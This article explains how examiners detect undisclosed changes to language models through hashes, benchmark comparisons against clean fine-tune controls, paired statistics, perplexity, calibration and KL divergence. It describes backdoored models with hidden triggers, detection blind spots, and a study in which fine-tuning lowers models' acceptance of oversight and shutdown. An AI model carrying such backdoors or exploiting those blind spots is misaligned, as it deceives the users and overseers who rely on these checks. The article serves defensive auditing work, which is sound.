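# Detecting undisclosed changes to AI models from shifts in benchmark scores, perplexity and calibration

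## What undisclosed tampering is, and when forensic tests are needed

Undisclosed tampering with a language model is a change to its weights that the supplier does not tell the recipient about. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. The change may be harmful or innocent. To detect it, an examiner compares the suspect model with a known reference model, usually the base model that the supplier names. The examiner looks for differences in test scores, in the probabilities the two models give to the same text, in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy and, where the examiner has the files, in the weights.

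An insurer that wants an assistant for its claims department might download a model from Hugging Face, the dominant public hub for sharing models. The model's page describes it as a well-known open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with some light extra training on insurance documents. The page names the base model and lists a few good scores, but does not give the training data or settings. The insurer can run the model and read every weight, but cannot tell from reading the weights what training produced them.

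Documentation this thin is common. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic documentation tool over 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found dataset information for 39.35% of them and training settings for 25.40%. Nearly every record had a description field, but only 211 descriptions held anything beyond placeholder text. Some information may be missing because the tool extracts only what it recognises. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, made a cruder count of the whole site and found even less. They collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% declared training datasets and 29.6% named a base model, though many of the rest may have no base to name. The insurer at least has a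 stated base to compare against. Without one, it would first have to trace the parent model.

The following sections describe the steps of such an examination in order, from choosing a comparison model to reaching a verdict. How much of it the insurer needs depends on what the supplier has claimed.

### Three supplier claims

A supplier may claim that the files are exactly the published weights, that an API serves model X, or that the model is X plus harmless fine-tuning. (An API, here, is an interface through which customers send prompts to a model on the provider's machines.)

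Ordinary cryptography can settle whether a model is an exact copy of the one the developer published. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. If the developer publishes the hashes, the recipient can recompute them and compare. A digital signature adds proof of who published them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, with a hash for each. If the signature is the developer's and every hash matches, the recipient has the published weights and doesn't need benchmarks to confirm it.

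Few recipients seem to check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue but that verification by the downloader is still manual. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish and reuse models and found that they verify base models by metadata and reputation, not by technical inspection. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined the code of open-source projects that load models flagged by a security scanner, and found no provenance check in any of the recurring patterns. That sample leans towards careless projects, since all of them used models that carried a public warning.

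Many people run a quantized copy of a model, in which someone, often a third party, has stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory. These copies are also hard to verify, because the developer's signature covers only the full-precision files. An outsider could check a copy by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes, but this requires a record of how the copy was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for such records in the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 in scope recorded everything needed, because none recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor architecture and floating-point settings). These omissions reflect poor record-keeping and are not evidence of sabotage. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details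 themselves and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. But where exact reproduction fails, rounding differences can hide tampering. In their calibration, small edits scattered over up to about 0.2% of the weights were indistinguishable from the effects of an honest build on a different machine. A user of a quantized copy may therefore need forensic comparison even to test the exact-copy claim.

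With the served-model claim there is nothing to hash, since the customer never receives the files. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the claim as a statistical hypothesis. Write $P_{spec}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the advertised model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $P_{actual}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability at the API. The provider is honest if

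$$P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x)$$

for all the prompts a customer might send. Checking for identical answers will not do. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, told each to pick the likeliest token at every step, and ran the same models (Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) locally with the same settings. The outputs never matched exactly, which they put down to differences in GPU arithmetic and serving software. So the examiner has to ask whether the outputs differ by more than honest serving explains. Special hardware can attest which model is running, but only if the provider installs it.

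The model a reseller serves is sometimes not the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known commercial models without documenting where the answers come from. They tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Three resellers are too few to estimate how common mismatches are across the trade.

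The harmless-adaptation claim is the insurer's case and the hardest of the three. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it costs orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. One common, cheap form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the addition can be the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which hold 65,536 numbers in total. With or without LoRA, fine-tuning is meant to make the weights the model runs with differ from the base model's, so a hash comparison would fail even if the supplier were honest.

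The supplier can sign the new files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a fresh signature after every such modification and allows for signed statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, so the recipient knows whom to distrust if it is false, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. The insurer already knows that the model has changed; it needs to know whether the change is larger than, or different from, what light training on insurance documents would cause. To find out, it has to measure the noise and compare the model with a control model that was honestly given the same kind of training.

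### What the examiner can reach

Access limits the examiner more than skill does. The levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" is used inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log-probabilities and even internal activations as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same word for server logs, system prompts and records of tool calls. Plain names are safer because they avoid this confusion. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of a word. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token.

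| Access | What the examiner gets | What it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to prompts | Benchmark scores; statistical comparison of outputs; confidence that the model states in words | The suspect's own probabilities |
| Log-probabilities | The same, plus log-probabilities for some tokens | Calibration; perplexity, if the API will score a text the examiner supplies; approximate KL divergence | Unlikely tokens below the API's cut-off; the weights |
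| Weights | The files | All of these without a cut-off; comparison of weights and activations; training of control models | The training history |

The levels are cumulative, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats them: whoever has the weights can compute the log-probabilities and generate the text.

An examiner can learn more from text alone with a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, collects answers from the API and computes how surprising each one is under the local copy. The served model's own probabilities stay hidden, but its answers can still have unusual probabilities under the local copy.

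Log-probabilities are a more sensitive test. Cai and colleagues rate them the strongest software-based check, but not accurate enough to be conclusive on their own, because the values vary slightly with hardware and serving software. API users also can't get them unless the provider chooses to return them. Cai and colleagues found that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, Together.ai for only one token, and Anthropic and Mistral not at all. The insurer has the files on its own disk, so it doesn't depend on a provider for these values.

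### The measures

The simplest evidence is the model's capability profile, which consists of its scores across many tests and a record of which individual questions it gets right. Three other measures use probabilities.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average negative log-probability is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83, as if the model were choosing each time among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens. If the suspect agrees on the first three tokens but gives the last one 0.05, its perplexity is 4.23. One token in four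 has moved the figure by half, which is a reason to use long texts.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's stated probabilities lie from its record of being right. The examiner sorts $n$ answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Say that a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.9 and it gets 48 right, a gap of 0.1. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.6 and it gets 26 right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Now let an altered version give the same answers with confidence 0.99 on the first group. Its accuracy is still 74%, and its ECE is 0.134. A benchmark score would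 have missed the difference.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $P$ for the reference model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ for the suspect's,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the suspect gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. Both models rank the same token first, so they would produce the same word if each always chose its most likely token. The divergence also depends on which model comes first in the calculation. With the suspect first, it is 0.092, so a report should state the order used.

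An examiner can turn any of these numbers into a test by picking a threshold above which to call a model altered. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags, so a test that flags 2 clean models out of 40 has a rate of 5%. A company may start legal action or retrain a product because of a wrong result, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, a paper on testing whether one model derives from another. AUROC measures how well a test separates altered models from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a random altered model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With three altered and three clean models there are nine pairs, and a test that orders eight of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.89. A test with a high AUROC can still miss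 many altered models at the strict threshold needed for a serious accusation.

### Changed, undisclosed, harmful

An examiner who reports tampering has established that the model changed and that the supplier did not disclose the change. Readers will tend to assume it was also harmful, but showing harm requires separate evidence.

Measurements can show that a model changed, but whether the supplier disclosed the change depends on what the supplier wrote. People openly publish models with the safety training removed, and Messenger (2026) observes in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that these models reach production both when someone deliberately chooses them and when attackers swap them in for legitimate weights. No test on the weights could tell these cases apart, because the weights can be identical in both.

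Secrecy does not imply harm either. Cai and colleagues list ordinary reasons for a silent substitution, including reducing memory use and rerouting requests when servers are busy. The customer has still not received what the provider advertised, but nobody intended sabotage. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold as one model carries the fingerprint of another, and add that the term does not establish what the operator intended. Disclosure also does not make a change safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies how task-specific fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour in publicly documented models that organisations reuse without repeating the original safety training. The insurer's supplier could be entirely truthful about the insurance documents and still have delivered a model that refuses less than its base model.

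Examiners worry most about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attacker wants the malicious behaviour to succeed fully when the trigger is present and the model to be as useful as normal when it is absent, so ordinary test scores may not change at all. The trigger can be a rare phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary subject terms or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, so examiners cannot test every possibility. The original developer, a later fine-tuner, someone who merges or quantizes models, or anyone who contaminates the training data could plant a backdoor. Researchers have built many working backdoors in models they poisoned themselves, but Matsuoka warns against reading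 these results as accusations. They are not evidence that the file on the insurer's disk contains a backdoor.

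## Choosing the comparison model and measuring the noise

If the supplier claims that a model is unchanged, the published model is the right comparison. For a declared adaptation such as the insurer's, comparing against the base model is misleading, because fine-tuning changes scores even on subjects the new data don't cover.

In *LP-SFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of the open model Qwen3-14B on a mix of mathematics, code and general instructions lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 80.51% to around 78%. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical, medical or scientific text. With LoRA, their average score on four benchmarks outside the training domain fell by 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. An examiner who compared one of these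 models with its base would find a real drop and might report it as tampering, even though nobody had hidden anything in the model.

### Training a clean control

The remedy is to compare the suspect model with a matched clean fine-tune. The examiner makes this control by giving the same base model the same kind and amount of training as the suspect, without any undisclosed changes the suspect may contain. Any remaining difference between the two is then not an effect of the disclosed training. The insurer would download the base model, collect insurance documents like those the supplier describes, and train the model on them.

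The training settings, as well as the data, have to match. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with two choices of learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and batch size (the number of examples behind each update). The two versions differed by 1.03 points on tool use and 9.27 points on general skills. If the supplier had used the harsher settings and the insurer the gentler ones, the insurer could mistake a nine-point difference caused by ordinary forgetting for sabotage. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had the same problem with a detector that compares weights, which wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a common size removed the false alarms, and the detector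 still caught every backdoored model in that run.

Fine-tuning runs with identical settings can still produce different scores. The domain-adaptation experiments included three full fine-tunes of OLMo-2-7B that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Their benchmark averages changed by −1.50, −8.22 and −8.86 points. Three such runs on Falcon3-7B stayed within a few tenths of a point of each other, so the spread is hard to predict without measuring it. If an examiner's only control was the −1.50 run, a suspect model with no undisclosed changes would look very suspicious at −8.86, and testing on more questions would only make the examiner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

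The examiner therefore needs several controls with different random seeds and, where the supplier's settings are unknown, a plausible range of settings. The examiner then checks whether the suspect falls outside the controls' spread. With five controls, an unaltered suspect trained in the same way will show the largest drop of the six models by chance one time in six. Reducing that to one in twenty takes nineteen controls. A wide spread also hides small alterations, so the insurer has a good reason to ask the supplier for the exact settings.

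Comparison with a control shows only that the suspect model learned something the control did not. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used controls trained on the same prompts as its backdoored models, to check that a method finds the backdoor and not just the training data. Such controls do not test whether the method can distinguish a hidden behaviour from a disclosed one. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably look much like one with a hidden whale behaviour, so the examiner still has to compare what the suspect model learned with what the supplier said it would learn.

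### When no matched control is possible

If the supplier's description is too vague to copy, or its data too unusual, one fallback is to compare the model with a set of clean fine-tunes of the same base on some other task. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on it, and found that the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Much of what fine-tuning does to the weights is evidently common to all tasks, so five or so clean models were enough to show what was normal, even when they came from a different task. But the evidence comes from one synthetic task and models of at most half a billion parameters. The fallback may work less well for benchmark scores, since the skills a model loses can depend on the task it was fine-tuned on.

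An examiner who has the weights can instead build a control from the suspect model's own behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trained a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger, so prompts near the trigger should show a gap between the two models. In eight backdoored models, the gap for prompts containing the trigger was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The gap was also unusually large for related prompts, such as questions merely about Harry Potter when the backdoor responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter.

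The method is less reliable when models differ for legitimate reasons. For example, two models with separate safety training refuse different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal procedure for distinguishing that from tampering. They also warn that such a comparison cannot establish intent. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, the method isn't expected to find it from ordinary prompts, because the string has no related topics that would reveal it.

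An examiner who has only text access and no control model can still report that the suspect model differs from its base, but cannot conclude from the measurements that it differs by more than the declared training would explain.

### Fixing the setup and running a null test

Differences in how the examiner runs the models can also look like differences between the models. The examiner should give every model the same prompts in the same chat template (the markup that wraps a message before the model reads it), and use the same decoding settings (the rules for picking each token), the same numerical precision and, if possible, the same machine. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers.

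The cause can be as small as rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which token the model picks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on the same 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command. On 1.3% of them, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they changed the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU, 2.4% to 2.8% of answers flipped. The flips in each direction nearly cancelled, so the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can be much less stable, and Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy deviations of up to 9% for them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources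 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this instability at three levels of precision, with 12 runtime configurations each, including runs in which the model always picked its most likely token.

Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to remove randomness, unless zero is the setting under study. On a true-or-false test, setting it to zero changes a 0.51 probability of answering correctly to 1 and a 0.49 probability to 0. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the part of the variance that asking the same questions repeatedly cannot reduce. It is better to ask each question several times and average the scores or, where a one-token answer is enough, to use the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

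Once the setup is fixed, the examiner runs a null test, which compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran every question twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two rounds typically differed by about 3 points on one set of questions, although the average difference over all 40 was 0.6. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Without this test, an examiner could mistake a 3-point difference caused by noise for a change in the model.

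### Standard errors and paired questions

The standard error says how far a score is likely to stray by chance. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the examiner knows only the two overall scores, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Suppose a clean control gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the suspect gets 775. The standard errors are 1.26 and 1.32 points, which combine to 1.83. The gap of 2.5 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 6.1 points, so the models could be equally good.

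But both models answered the same questions, and most of the uncertainty in that calculation comes from whether the questions happened to be easy or hard, which affected both alike. A paired test compares the models question by question. Say that both were right on 750 questions and both wrong on 175. On 50 the control alone was right, and on 25 the suspect alone. With $b = 50$ and $c = 25$,

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

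which comes to 0.86 points. The same 2.5-point gap is now 2.9 standard errors, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.2. To get this precision from the unpaired calculation, the examiner would need about four and a half times as many questions.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 75 questions on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 50 to 25 or more uneven, in either direction, occurs about once in two hundred tries. Kübler and colleagues adapted the test to language models and could detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. Their version tests only for drops, so an examiner who also wants to catch improvements should count uneven splits in both directions.

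Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to a given question. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 50% needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

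All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions that share a passage, or are translations of each other, carry less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The formulas also leave out random variation between training runs, so a significant difference from a single control does not establish tampering.

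### Thresholds, known doses and the smallest detectable shift

The examiner should write down the threshold before looking at the suspect model's results. With twenty independent benchmarks, each with a 5% false positive rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model. Picking out the most striking result afterwards also exaggerates its size. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points in one kind of behaviour, then tested it again with new questions and measured a drop of 12 points.

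A threshold that clean models rarely cross may also be too high to detect altered models. To check, the examiner alters copies of the base model at increasing strengths and records the strength at which the test begins to detect the change. The result applies only to the type of alteration used. A test that detects widespread harmful training may never detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the test questions.

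The last step is to state the smallest shift that the test could reliably have detected. By convention, this is the shift that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. In the example above, that is 5.1 points for the unpaired comparison and 2.4 for the paired one. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 independent questions.

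*MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, publishes this figure for each of its tests, averaged over pairs of models. It ranges from 0.008 to 0.087 among the tests listed, so a result of "no difference found" can leave room for a much larger change on one test than on another. When the insurer finds no difference, it should report how large a change it could have missed.

### Kaplan's test of known alterations

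Kaplan applied all of this to changes in a model's "disposition", meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. The study used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources and influence that its task doesn't need. Thirty more tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The models saw six paraphrases of each question, and Kaplan treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. Another 35 prompts were harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate language model judged whether each answer was aligned. When it scored the same replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more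 than using a better judge.

Kaplan fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a known share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and increasing that share from one version to the next. Every version of a model used the same questions and settings, so the version with no harmful answers served as the matched clean fine-tune. The table shows the percentage-point change from that control in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

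| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable shift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, although the change at 25% was still within the noise. The contrast was sharpest at 75%, where the model was statistically within 3 points of the clean control with reasoning on and 30 points worse with reasoning off.

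In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model didn't seem to be producing misaligned reasoning and then giving aligned answers. Kaplan suggests that training on plain answers may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning may allow its original safety training to take effect again. Reasoning also pushed every version towards a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences to show, but that cannot explain a 30-point gap.

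The clean control was necessary here too, because an honest medical fine-tune would have looked alarming in both its refusals and its activations when compared with the unmodified model. Training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points on Llama and by 31 on Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned those comparisons and calls them exploratory. A measure of Qwen's activations meant to track power-seeking shifted steadily as the share of harmful content rose, but training on correct advice alone had already shifted it about twice as far as adding the harmful content did.

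The study covers only two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, two training topics (the other was financial advice), one size of training set and three kinds of behaviour in chat. Most doses had a single training run, including the 90%, 95% and 99% doses used to locate the jump with reasoning on. The comparisons with reasoning on also span different servers, so they are subject to the 3-point variation between servers. Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the shift. The questions looked like test questions, and the study did not include a model that hides a change on purpose. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much of the shift in larger models.

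Even so, an examiner should test any reasoning model with reasoning both on and off, since the extra test takes little effort and skipping it could miss a large change. The insurer should do this even if it plans to keep reasoning on, because somebody may later shorten or disable it to save money.

Individual dimensions need checking as well as the average. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. The drop in acceptance of oversight was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Kübler and colleagues describe a way to check both levels without picking out the worst score after seeing the results. One of their tests pools all the questions and works best when a change is spread widely. Another checks whether the largest single drop is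 larger than chance would produce among that many benchmarks. An examiner who reports a change when either test detects one must allow for up to twice the false positive rate of a single test.

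## Comparing benchmark scores

Once the examiner has scored the suspect and the clean controls on the same questions, the result is a list of score changes, one for each benchmark. Written as a vector, it is

$$\Delta = (s_1 - c_1,\ s_2 - c_2,\ \ldots,\ s_K - c_K)$$

where $s_k$ is the suspect's score on benchmark $k$ and $c_k$ is the controls' average score on it. A suspect that is 4 points worse than the controls at general knowledge, 5 points better at mathematics and 1 point worse at following instructions has the vector (−4, 5, −1). The average change is zero, so anyone who looked only at the average would think the two models were equivalent.

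Some benchmarks are noisier than others, so the examiner divides each change by its standard error before comparing them. If the standard errors are 1, 2.5 and 1 points, the changes become −4, 2 and −1 standard errors, and the 4-point drop in general knowledge is stronger evidence than the 5-point gain in mathematics. The examiner can also build the vector from individual questions, entering −1 if only the control was right, +1 if only the suspect was right, and 0 otherwise.

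### Why training changes some skills and spares others

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to fit new examples, with no check on skills that those examples don't use, so some skills can deteriorate while others stay intact. For example, *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model that other researchers had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" to a question about buying a car. When asked to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model specialised in programming may answer a question about a US president and then add computer code.

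Common benchmarks can fail to detect such changes. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They then tested the models on 28 benchmarks covering what they know, how they behave by default and how reliably they follow formats and instructions. After training on the legal mixture, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction-following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. If the insurer ran only the first two tests on such a model, it would miss the drop in robustness.

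The profile also depended on the training method. Training on example answers caused the largest changes in the study. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, caused smaller changes and could restore some of what training on example answers had damaged. The pattern differed between model families, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. An examiner therefore has no standard profile of a legitimate fine-tune to compare against.

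A score may also drop because the model's answer format changed, even if its skill did not. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) scored models both by searching for an answer in a fixed format and by having another language model judge the complete response. After fine-tuning, the fixed-format scores dropped by 5 to 40 points on several benchmarks, while the judge's scores stayed stable. The models could still produce the correct answers but had stopped putting them in the required format. An examiner who sees a sudden large drop should read some of the failed answers before drawing conclusions.

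### What single questions add

A benchmark score can stay nearly the same when a model changes, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions and then tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the score rose by only 0.05 points even though about one answer in fourteen had changed between right and wrong.

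McNemar's test would not flag a change that produces equal gains and losses, because it only checks whether the disagreements favour one model. The examiner should also compare the total number of disagreements with the number between two clean controls. Suppose two controls disagree on 70 of 1,000 questions, and the suspect model disagrees with each of them on 110, split evenly between gains and losses. The scores match and McNemar's test detects no difference, but the suspect model differs from the controls more than they differ from each other. With more controls, the examiner can see how much the number of disagreements varies among clean models.

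Guessing inflates these counts. If two models flipped a coin on every true-or-false question, 25% of answers would appear to go from right to wrong and another 25% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips. For questions with $k$ options, and accuracies $a_1$ before training and $a_2$ after it, they estimate the share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance as

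$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_1}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_2)$$

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this comes to 3%. That is probably too low, because the formula assumes the two models' errors are unrelated, but both models are likely to struggle with the same hard questions. If both guessed at random on the same 40% of questions and answered the rest correctly, chance alone would turn 7.5% of answers from right to wrong. Counting the flips between clean controls avoids this problem, because that count already includes flips caused by guessing.

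Individual flips are also unstable during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models' answers often alternated between right and wrong from one saved copy to the next. Models solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some point in training but got those questions wrong at the end. The questions that a suspect model newly gets wrong may therefore depend on when the supplier stopped training it.

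Even so, the pattern of right and wrong answers contains a lot of information that the total does not. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 published models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two of the models gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, only 14 apart. But on 2,158 questions (37%), one was right and the other wrong. For comparison, Kübler and colleagues saw 1.3% of answers flip when they ran one model twice, and the light medical fine-tune changed about 7%. These three figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests and models.

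LSIRM, the latent space item response model, places every model and every question on a map. It predicts the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly from

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - d_{mi}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall ability, $\beta_i$ is how easy the question is, and $d_{mi}$ is the distance between them on the map. If ability and easiness add up to 2, a question at distance 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and a question at distance 3 has a 27% chance. Two models can thus have the same ability and still succeed on different questions. In a smaller set of 100 models, the map improved predictions of answers that the researchers had withheld, even after they had allowed for each model's performance by task and by correct answer. The patterns are therefore more than noise.

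Benchmark scores don't always reflect skill. On one task with 250 yes-or-no questions, a model was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "no". Another model had the opposite results. They scored 49% and 51% but disagreed on every question, presumably because one nearly always said yes and the other nearly always said no. Harmless training can produce such habits. Two published fine-tunes of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but on one task, one was about 30 points more accurate than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points less accurate when it was C.

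Luo and colleagues also found that the patterns depended on whether the evaluator scored an option's letter or its full text, so an examiner needs to score every model the same way. They studied differences between ordinary models and did not look for tampering. The approach is most useful for explaining an unusual number of disagreements, which may come from a preference for the letter A.

### Two opposed results on TruthfulQA

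Two 2026 studies disagree on whether a backdoor changes a model's capability profile. Both used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

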